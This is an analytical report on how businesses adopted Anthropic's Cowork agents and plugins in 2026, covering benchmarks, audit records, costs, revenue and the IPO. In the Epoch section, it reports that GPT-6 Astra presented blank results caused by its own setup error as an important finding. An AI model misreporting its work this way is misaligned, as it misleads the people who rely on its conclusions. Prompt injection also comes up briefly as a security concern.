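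ServiceNow and Salesforce are closer to the 1,000-seat example. ServiceNow beat revenue forecasts in late October, but slower contract growth pushed its shares down 19% before the market opened on 29 October, according to *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026). Slower growth is different from the shrinking revenue in the example, and customers can sign fewer new contracts for many reasons besides AI.

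Salesforce's revenue for the quarter to October rose 13% to $11.63 billion. That included $470 million from the data company Informatica, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Salesforce completed that purchase in November 2025, so the year-earlier quarter included none of Informatica's sales. Without them, revenue grew about 8.5%.

The forecast for the following quarter, which implied growth of 8% to 10%, disappointed investors, and the shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Much of the apparent slowdown from 13% is because Informatica had already been part of Salesforce for most of the year-earlier quarter. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, also fell by a third. Salesforce expected its contracted revenue for the next twelve months to grow by 9%, when analysts had hoped for 11%.

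Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called its seats "durable" and said customers were signing longer contracts. Longer contracts protect revenue for a while, but they may also delay seat cuts by customers that have fewer workers. According to Lange, the share price was about 11 times the next year's expected profits and already reflected some loss of seats, though that loss had not yet reduced Salesforce's total sales.

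## The view that companies will adopt AI agents slowly

Salesforce's sales were still growing in the autumn of 2026, as one would expect if few companies had yet handed much of their work to agents. Some people at Anthropic's own event in February had expected roughly this. They thought companies' use of agents did not yet justify either the hopes or the fears about them.

Kate Jensen opened the event by calling the excitement of 2025 mostly premature. Steve Hasker, whose company Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers and accountants, then told the executives' panel that the tools were "in many senses ahead of the change management", VentureBeat reported. Law firms, auditors and corporate legal departments would have to reorganise their work to benefit from the tools, and Hasker thought they would need about 18 months to catch up. That would be around August 2027, so neither weak demand for office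 agents in 2026 nor a few early successes would prove him wrong.

### Reorganising the work

At the same event, Anthropic's Peter McCrory said a better model might not be enough, because an agent also needs the right information at the right moment, and some of that information may be known only to a colleague. He called this an organisational problem, not a technical one. For example, a new plugin for reviewing suppliers cannot take into account that a supplier often delivers late if nobody has written that down.

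Technical managers reported similar obstacles in a survey that Anthropic ran with the consultancy Material in late 2025. According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 46% of organisations named connecting agents to existing systems as an obstacle to wider use, 42% named data quality and 39% named change management. About 80% also said that agents had already brought a measurable return. The survey covered more than 500 technical leaders, who are probably keener on agents than managers in departments such as accounting.

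In March, the portfolio manager Carlos Salas wrote in the forum discussion Kostov had started that large finance firms were experimenting with Claude, but that smaller ones would move more slowly because of compliance, data licences, auditability and the work of fitting agents into existing routines. He expected simpler uses of language models to become common within a couple of years, but thought agents were "firmly in the hype phase". He admitted that his sample was small.

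Data licences are an obstacle even for a firm that already pays for its data. LSEG had told investors that an agent replacing a human trader would need its own licence, so a bank has to agree with each supplier on what its agents may read before it can work out the agents' cost.

Anthropic's early customers were also cautious about what they delegated. When it made Cowork generally available in April, Anthropic said that finance, legal, marketing and operations departments were giving Claude tasks that surrounded their core work, such as project updates, slides for colleagues and short research projects, rather than the core work itself. This fits the view that companies will adopt agents slowly, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate how much its customers delegated.

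Epic's experience suggests otherwise. Seth Hain said that more than half of the company's use of Claude Code was by people outside software development, including support staff whom Epic had not expected to use it. Epic had introduced AI to doctors gradually, starting with summaries of medical records that linked to the original notes so that doctors could check them, and only later adding agents that did more by themselves.

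### Confidential data and security

The analyst Jacob Bourne cited security as a reason for companies to hesitate. An agent is most useful when it can open a company's contracts, accounts and email, which are the files a company most wants to protect. Prompt injection adds to the danger, and CSIS noted that many existing defences stop fewer than half of sophisticated attacks on coding agents.

In March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) told users to avoid giving Cowork access to files with sensitive information, and the company still gave that advice in November. An investment bank that followed it strictly could hardly use the investment-banking plugin, which reviews documents from unannounced deals. In practice, a bank would have to decide which confidential files were worth the risk.

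Some customers go further and require Anthropic to keep none of their conversations. That protects their secrets but makes it harder to notice someone misusing Claude through many requests that each look harmless. On 24 November Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that looks for such patterns while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

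### Missing records

Companies in regulated industries often have to show who did what, and in February they could not do this with Cowork. Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs, its data exports or its Compliance API, which lets a company's software collect records of how staff use Claude. Anthropic told customers that needed such records not to use Cowork for regulated work.

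Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* explains why the university, which had bought Claude Enterprise, switched Cowork off for everyone in February. Its most critical concern was that the audit records did not cover Cowork. If an employee pointed Cowork at a folder of student records, nobody at the university could see what Claude had read or changed. The conversation history stayed on the employee's laptop, where it could remain indefinitely or disappear when someone wiped the machine. Syracuse also objected that it could not limit Cowork to chosen departments. It kept offering Claude's chat service and Claude Code, which the audit records did cover.

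Anthropic has since removed several of these limits, though some of the changes apply only to Enterprise customers:

| Matter | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance records | None for Cowork | Available through the Compliance API |
| Who can use Cowork | Everyone in the organisation or no one | Enterprise customers can choose teams |
| History stored on staff computers | Administrators could not export or manage it | Enterprise administrators can retrieve it but not delete it |
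| Patient data | No regulated work that needs an audit trail | Covered by a privacy agreement, with restrictions |
| Prompt injection | Risk "non-zero" | Risk "non-zero" |

The control over teams came with Cowork's general release, which Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes* (2026) dates to 9 April. Compliance records followed on 11 August, according to Anthropic's blog index. They contain the user's identity and requests, Claude's replies, the tools it used and the time. Coverage began as a beta. It excludes sessions that customers run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

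American hospitals and insurers need a further contract because the health-privacy law HIPAA requires one from suppliers that handle patient data. From 14 July they could set up the necessary configuration themselves, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). According to Anthropic's current help page, the contract then covers Cowork sessions on a user's own computer, but the customer cannot run Cowork in the cloud. Employees therefore have to keep their laptops open until Claude finishes a task.

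These dates complicate Hasker's account. He described organisations that were not ready for the tools, but a bank that had to keep records had to wait for Anthropic to provide those records, more than five months after the finance plugins came out. The bank could then begin its own approval process, which can also take months.

Records also do not settle who is responsible for a bad result. Sridhar Masam of the New York Stock Exchange told the panel that his engineers were used to building, testing and releasing software that behaves predictably. Because AI output varies, he thought their responsibility now continued every day after release, as they monitored the system. He said regulated companies nonetheless had to move "from risk avoidance to risk calibration".

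### Tests on bankers' work

Monitoring matters less if agents rarely make mistakes. In 2026, several groups tested how often agents make mistakes by giving them complete office tasks and grading the files they produced.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. A task might require a valuation in Excel, a set of slides for a client, or both. Bankers took five hours per task on average, and up to 21. The agents had the same documents as the bankers and could search market data and company filings. An automated grader checked each result against about 150 requirements written for that task. It agreed with human graders 88% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with one another.

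The best of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, met a little over half of the requirements. Lau and colleagues also asked bankers how close a sample of the work was to being ready to send to their boss, and the bankers rated none of it ready as it stood. With the pass mark set at work needing only light edits, GPT-5.4 passed 16% of the tasks, and it passed 13% of them on all three attempts. Nearly half of the models passed no more than 4%.

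These results are for models available in early spring, including Claude Opus 4.6. Lau and colleagues ran them in an open-source program for agents, without Cowork or its finance plugins. A plugin's written procedures might have prevented some mistakes, particularly in formatting and in following the bank's conventions.

### Building a spreadsheet from nothing

A later test, *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), did include Cowork. It tested more than 20 combinations of model and program on building 101 finance spreadsheets. In the original *MBABench* (2026), even the best agents often missed basic professional standards. In the new version, each agent received the inputs, the instructions and a sheet of house rules like those a firm gives its staff. The hardest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours.

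To pass a task, an agent had to answer every question correctly and break only a few of up to 126 rules about the quality of the workbook. The rules cover, for example, whether formulas are readable and whether a colleague could easily change the start date. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding program, passed 16% of the tasks. The figure in the bankers' test was the same, but the tasks and pass marks differ, so this does not mean that agents had made no progress since April. Poeltl and colleagues acknowledge support from OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company's agents did especially well on the test.

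Agents did much better on the numbers alone. The top ones solved most of the easy tasks, and the best got every answer right on 59% of those rated medium or harder. On the hardest group it managed 45%. Poeltl and colleagues went through the wrong answers and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of attempts with wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
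| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt from cash while a credit line sat unused |
| No usable file | 15% | Leaving every answer blank |
| Faulty construction | 11% | Including 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for implausible results | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers pass 100% |

The stronger Claude and GPT agents seldom made mistakes in building or delivering the file. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of their failures. These failures are harder for a reviewer to spot because the formulas work and the result looks reasonable, as with the wrong year's revenue in the Alder example.

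One task required a company's finances for each of 3,653 days, then a valuation and answers to 130 questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Cowork, answered every question correctly. Seven other agents got one question about shareholders' capital wrong, giving the total of $933.6 million instead of the cash movement of $26.4 million.

Cowork still failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period, and the workbook broke when someone changed the main inputs substantially. An analyst who needed a single valuation could have used the workbook, but a firm that planned to update it every quarter could not. Whether 16% is a fair summary of the agents' usefulness therefore depends on what the customer wants the file for.

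### Other office work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own employees' work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

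In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled about the models.

Hong and colleagues also found that Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so they dropped chart-making from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. This suggests that companies might adopt agents one small task at a time, even while overall scores stay low. The newest models did not change the general result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard.

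### When checking cancels the saving

An agent can fail most of its tasks and still save time, provided its mistakes are quick to find and fix. The average time a person spends on each task is then:

Time with an agent = checking time + share of drafts that fail × repair time

Suppose a task takes a banker five hours without help, checking the agent's draft takes one hour, and 16% of drafts are good enough. The checking and repair times are invented.

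| Time to repair a failed draft | Average time with the agent | Saving on five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (start again) | 5.2 hours | None |
| 2.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 38% |
| 1 hour | 1.8 hours | 63% |

If the banker has to start again after every failure, the agent saves time only when more than 20% of its drafts pass. But if the banker can fix a failed draft in an hour, the agent saves a lot of time even with a 16% pass rate. The published pass rates therefore aren't enough to determine how much time a company would save, and it would learn more by timing its own staff on a few dozen real tasks.

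The calculation also assumes that the reviewer finds every mistake. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks in which a cell summarising the error checks could show "OK" while some of those checks were broken. A reviewer who relied on that cell would finish sooner and miss the problem.

### Unexpected bills

Complaints about cost became prominent in June, as Anthropic filed its first paperwork to go public. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that a consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Neither the consultant nor the client was named, and the sum is very large, about a third of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first quarter. The story is better evidence of what people in the industry found believable than of what companies typically spend.

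Axios also cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. This is consistent with Anthropic's survey, in which 80% reported a measurable return. A 5% saving is measurable, but it may not cover the cost of the software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

The spreadsheet test gives a rough idea of what an agent's work costs. Poeltl and colleagues spent over $57,000 on about 2,000 attempts, or roughly $28 each across cheap and expensive models. That is much less than a company would pay a financial analyst for the several hours the same work takes. But a company that ran 1,000 such tasks every working day would spend about $600,000 a month, and it would pay for failed attempts too. Staff who start these tasks may never see the bill, but since April, Enterprise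 administrators have been able to set a spending limit for each team.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* said in June that some organisations had already pulled back from Claude Code because of usage costs. Forrester expected prices to come under more pressure once Anthropic had public shareholders, and advised customers to avoid long contracts and consider using several models.

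Anthropic's list prices have fallen so far. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, came close to Fable 5 at half the price. In November Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, compared with $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A customer's bill can still rise if its agents take on longer jobs.

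Rival models were cheaper for some work. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill, told Axios that some open-source models were as good as the expensive ones, and called the risk of businesses switching "existential". None of the small finance firms Salas had worked with wanted Claude, mainly because it was expensive and lighter open-source models already saved them enough time.

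Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reached a similar judgment about high-end models in a test released in November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* compared models on 206 tasks from fields including finance and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and described Fable 5.2 as smart but too expensive for many tasks. A company might reasonably reserve such a model for difficult valuations and use a cheaper one to sort receipts.

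### Losing access to Claude

Customers also learned in 2026 that the American government could interrupt their supply. In the week of the February launch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of Claude by the military. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*.

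Hegseth threatened either to force Anthropic to comply under a Korean War-era production law or to label it a supply-chain risk, a classification the government usually reserves for companies tied to hostile states. The Pentagon later applied the label. The label mattered to more customers than the contract did, because a manufacturer that sells to the military might have to keep Claude out of that work, or might find it simpler not to use Claude at all.

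The second interruption affected everyone who used Anthropic's best models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access. According to Louie in *TAI #209*, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company decided it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Louie wrote that many people had started giving Fable real work in those three days.

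Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, and Anthropic offered customers extra usage (Claude Marketplaces, 2026). While it was unavailable, customers could use Anthropic's older models. For an analyst, that might have meant slower or weaker work. A company that had built an automated process around Fable would have had to retest it with another model, then decide whether to switch back.

There is little sign that the Pentagon dispute drove ordinary businesses away. In April Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures cited by Axios from Ramp, a spending-management service. Most of those customers presumably had no military contracts to protect.

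By August, however, many companies that used Anthropic's tools for building agents relied mainly on another supplier's. In a VentureBeat survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 17 of the 45 companies using Anthropic's Claude Platform (38%) called it their main system for running agents, compared with 52 of 75 (69%) for OpenAI's equivalent. The samples are small, and the survey concerned tools for developers, so it provides little evidence about accountants using Cowork. The June shutdown may have made some companies wary of depending on Anthropic, but the same pattern could come from price, older contracts with OpenAI, or the habit of combining suppliers that Masam had described in February.

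## What customers spent after February

A survey of a few dozen companies cannot show how much businesses as a whole were spending on Claude. Anthropic (2026) provided better evidence on 26 October when it filed a Form S-1, the prospectus that sets out a company's accounts and risks before it sells shares to the American public. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third-quarter results. The 2026 figures are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

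### Revenue by quarter

Anthropic took in almost $17 billion between July and September, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, also gives totals of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $4.585 billion for the full year, which leaves $2.04 billion for the last quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added |
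|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $0.66 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $2.69 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.82 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.40 billion |

The accounts support the run-rate figures that Anthropic had given investors. Patience put the run rate at $47 billion in late May, which implies about $11.8 billion a quarter. Actual revenue for April to June was only slightly lower.

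Growth then slowed sharply. Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue in the third quarter than in the second. But the third quarter's 47% growth rate was almost the same as the rate at the end of 2025, so the faster growth in the first half of 2026 looks like the exception.

Price cuts explain a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

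Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put more weight on competition. He thought Anthropic's models had lost ground over the summer because users disliked several Opus releases and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The government's order against Fable 5 is a weaker explanation, because almost all of the 19-day shutdown fell in June, in the quarter when revenue grew fastest.

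Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again, and Sacra estimates that the annual run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $20 billion a quarter, 18% more than in the third quarter. As a group, the customers who complained about their bills in June had not cut their spending.

Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5, its newest model at the time, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). A customer that switched from Opus 5 would have to run about two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

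### Profits and losses

Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, a profit of $974 million in the second, and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

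The computing bill is more relevant to whether the business can pay for itself. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025. That rose to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third. The spending covers training new models as well as answering customers' requests, so these figures cannot show whether any particular product makes money.

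The net loss for the third quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 and can exchange the loan for shares now worth $300, the company records the extra $200 as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's rising value therefore produced large losses on paper, while its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

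### Large customers

In the twelve months to September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. Together they provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Of these, more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million and about 250 at least $10 million. In February, Anthropic had counted just over 500 customers spending more than $1 million a year, so that group nearly quadrupled in about seven months.

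The 11,900 larger customers paid an average of about $2.2 million, although most paid less than $1 million. About 40 million smaller customers provided the remaining $9.2 billion. That is about $230 each per year, or $19 a month, close to the price of a single Pro subscription.

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no customer exceeded 10%. The five spent roughly $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each, so losing one of them would cost Anthropic around 5% of its revenue.

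This dependence seems to be falling. Customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter, which leaves 21% for the five. The top five provided one-quarter of revenue over the nine months, so their share in the first half must have been about 29%, assuming both figures refer to the same five companies.

*The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic counted those marketplaces as customers, at least one would almost certainly have accounted for more than 10% of revenue. The customer figures must therefore refer mostly to the companies that use Claude, not the cloud providers that sell it.

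The marketplace figure also gives a rough idea of how much gross booking adds to revenue. If the cloud providers kept a hypothetical 20% of each sale, net booking would have reduced Anthropic's first-half revenue by about 10%, which would change the valuation multiples only modestly.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms. Fried reported that some outside experts suspect much of this revenue comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a model vast numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic would lose this revenue if it fully enforced its rules.

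Anthropic can also lose customers when its products compete with theirs. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. One company of that size hardly affects $17 billion of quarterly revenue, but Anthropic's other partners could do the same if they came to see Anthropic mainly as a competitor.

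### What 900% retention means

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier:

Net revenue retention = revenue now from last year's customers ÷ their revenue a year ago

The calculation counts customers who have left as spending nothing and excludes anyone who joined during the year. At 900%, a group of customers that paid $1 million a year earlier now pays $9 million, an increase of 800%.

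The increase need not be typical of the group. In this invented example, ten customers each paid $100,000 a year earlier:

| Customers | What they did | Paid a year ago | Pay now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Left | $200,000 | $0 |
| 3 | Kept spending the same | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | Quadrupled their spending | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 2 | Increased it more than 37-fold | $200,000 | $7,500,000 |
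| 10 | | $1,000,000 | $9,000,000 |

Half of these customers left or spent no more than before, yet retention for the group is 900%. A few very large increases could have raised Anthropic's figure in a similar way.

Analysts had not expected this. In June, PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, conservatively estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%. At 140%, the customers who had paid $1 million would now pay $1.4 million.

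The low starting point helps explain the difference. In September 2025, Claude Code had been generally available for only four months, and many companies were still running small trials. An ordinary expansion from a trial with 20 programmers to a full service for several hundred could increase a customer's spending many times over.

Retention also gives a rough idea of where the growth came from. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. If the 900% retention rate applies to all of it, that quarter's customers would have paid about $12.4 billion a year later, or 73% of the total, and customers who joined during the year would have paid only about a quarter.

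Growth at this rate cannot last long. Half of the Fortune 500 now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter, Fried reported. Another year of 900% retention would raise that share to less than 0.9%, which is possible. A second year would raise it to as much as 8%, which few companies could pay without large savings elsewhere.

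### Usage without long contracts

A high retention rate measures what customers did over the past year, but those who pay by usage are not obliged to keep spending. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of service that Anthropic had not yet provided, equal to about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic itself had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months and about half the total due before 2031. Reports on the October prospectus gave lower totals for these commitments, partly because Anthropic had not yet published an overall figure.

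Contracted revenue would therefore cover at most a fifth of the next year's commitments. Anthropic could pay for that year from its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In later years, it will depend on customers choosing to keep using Claude and to use more of it.

### Coding and office work

The February plugins were for accountants, bankers and recruiters, so spending on office work is a better measure of them than total spending. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed Cowork's revenue. Sacra, Fried and Rijo all went through the prospectus, and none reports a figure.

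The accounts divide revenue by how customers pay. Usage charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Both amounts include spending on coding and on other work. A programmer and an accountant can have the same subscription, and usage charges cover everything from Claude Code to customer-service software that another company has built on Claude.

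The limited evidence suggests that coding was the larger source. Patience attributed the growth in run rate up to May mainly to enterprise adoption and Claude Code. In February, Claude Code made up about 18% of the run rate, not counting companies that buy access to Claude's models for their own coding tools.

Employers spent less than $75 a month on average for each person who used Claude Enterprise for work other than coding, according to Rijo. The standard Enterprise seat costs $20 a month, with usage charged on top, which would leave no more than $55 for the work itself. Each attempt in the spreadsheet test by Poeltl and colleagues cost about $28, so $55 would pay for about two attempts a month. The test's tasks were unusually long, and the average includes people who rarely open Claude, but this level of spending does not suggest that many office workers were giving Claude hours of work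 every day.

Anthropic would need about 7.5 million users paying $75 a month to earn a tenth of its third-quarter revenue. The consulting and accounting firm Deloitte, one of its largest customers, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If Deloitte paid $75 a month for each of them, Anthropic would receive about $420 million a year, roughly 0.5% of its October run rate.

Anthropic gave a more encouraging account of Cowork's adoption, saying that it had "outpaced" Claude Code's at the same stage. But Cowork had an advantage, because Anthropic had a much larger customer base when it released Cowork in January 2026 than when it released Claude Code in February 2025. Existing subscribers could also try Cowork without buying anything new, so adoption may have grown quickly while revenue grew slowly.

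Cowork could have made a successful start in office work without visibly affecting Anthropic's accounts, because even if its revenue had grown as fast as Claude Code's, it would still have been a small part of the business. Claude Code reached a run rate of $1 billion in November 2025, nine months after its release as a research preview. Cowork was nine months old in October 2026, when Anthropic's total run rate was about $80 billion. A Cowork run rate of $1 billion would have been just over 1% of that total, and $3 billion would have been less than 4%.

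Neither Ramp's count of business customers nor the usage data Peter McCrory presented in February shows how much customers spent on each kind of work. But the low spending per person fits Anthropic's statement in April that departments were using Cowork mostly for tasks around their core work.

In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat service, so a user can ask a question and then delegate a long task in the same conversation. The two products may soon be harder to separate, and future figures for "Cowork" could include many people who never chose to use an agent.

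### Compared with the software market

The accounts also give a sense of how much software Claude could have replaced so far. Fried quoted the technology analyst Ben Bajarin as saying that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. If all of that revenue had come out of software budgets, it would have equalled about 2.4% of enterprise software spending outside China.

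The real effect was probably smaller. Much of the revenue came from coding, where companies are likely to weigh the cost of Claude against programmers' time. Some came from software companies that use Claude in the products they sell. Total revenue doesn't prove that software companies are safe, since a customer can cancel 300 software licenses and pay Anthropic very little for the agents that replace them. But the sums were too small in 2026 for Claude to have directly displaced a large part of the industry.

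### Series H

Investors raised their valuation of Anthropic before the public accounts were available. On 28 May, the company announced a Series H round of $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. Dragoneer had co-led Series G, and Sequoia had taken part in it.

Before the new money, Series H valued Anthropic at $900 billion, about 2.4 times the $380 billion at which Series G had left it fifteen weeks earlier. Run-rate revenue had grown faster, from $14 billion to $47 billion, so the new investors paid less for each dollar of it:

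| | Series G, February | Series H, May | Public offering, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $30 billion | $65 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Valuation, including new money | $380 billion | $965 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Run-rate revenue | $14 billion | $47 billion | About $80 billion (Sacra's estimate) |
| Valuation divided by run rate | About 27 | About 21 | About 19 |

By late May, the $380 billion Series G valuation was only about eight times run-rate revenue. The investors had been right about growth, but the later accounts suggest that much of it came from programmers. ICONIQ's argument that Cowork would repeat Claude Code's success remained unproven.

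### The public offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). The company had planned to charge between $70 and $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

The $81.3 billion in early reports of the offering covered 980 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks managing the sale had then used their option to buy another 147 million. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026), this raised the total to about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees and existing shareholders received the rest. Anthropic also completed a private share sale at the same time.

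Reports of the company's value appear to contradict one another. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The shares closed their first day 17% higher, at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower value of $1.3 trillion.

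The larger figure is fully diluted, so it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but that have not been issued yet. The smaller one presumably counts only existing shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion on a fully diluted basis at the end of the first day. This basis is also better for comparisons with Series G and Series H, because private valuations normally include such shares.

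The $83 price can't be compared directly with the $259.14 that most Series G investors paid per share. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, compared with about 1.5 billion in February, so Anthropic must have split its shares since then. It had also issued new shares, so the Series G investors gained less than the fourfold rise in the company's valuation.

The share price has since swung sharply. It fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) recorded a price of $112.71 on the morning of 2 December. Anthropic published no new quarterly results during those two weeks, so the swings are poor evidence that customers changed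 what they were buying. Even at $73.85 a share, the company was worth about three and a half times its Series G valuation.

Forrester warned customers in June that public shareholders might push Anthropic to raise its prices, but those shareholders have little formal power to do so. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The computing contracts may put more pressure on prices, because Anthropic has to pay for them regardless of how much its customers use.

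## Anthropic's office products after February

Anthropic's computing contracts gave it a strong reason to sell to office workers other than programmers. Most of these workers already had software for their jobs, often from Anthropic's partners. The company said in February that Claude would work alongside such programs, but its releases from April to November better show where it was willing to compete with them.

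### Four tests

Nearly every release involved partners. That is weak evidence by itself, because a company can supply a business with one product and compete with it through another. Four questions are more useful:

| Question | Anthropic is a supplier if | Anthropic is a competitor if |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | Records stay in the software company's system | Customers create and keep their work in Claude |
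| Who bills the customer? | The software company still gets paid, by seat or by use | A Claude subscription covers the work |
| Who controls the screen? | People open the software company's program | People open Claude, and the other program runs in the background |
| Do partners' sales grow? | They grow faster among customers who use Claude | They grow more slowly, or shrink, among those customers |

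The first two tests mostly show which company earns money now. Whose program people have open on screen matters more in the long run, because customers can more easily replace a program that nobody opens.

Sales would be the best evidence, but software companies rarely publish separate figures for customers who use Claude. A partner's total sales can also rise while it loses business to Claude that it would otherwise have won.

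### Cowork becomes part of Claude

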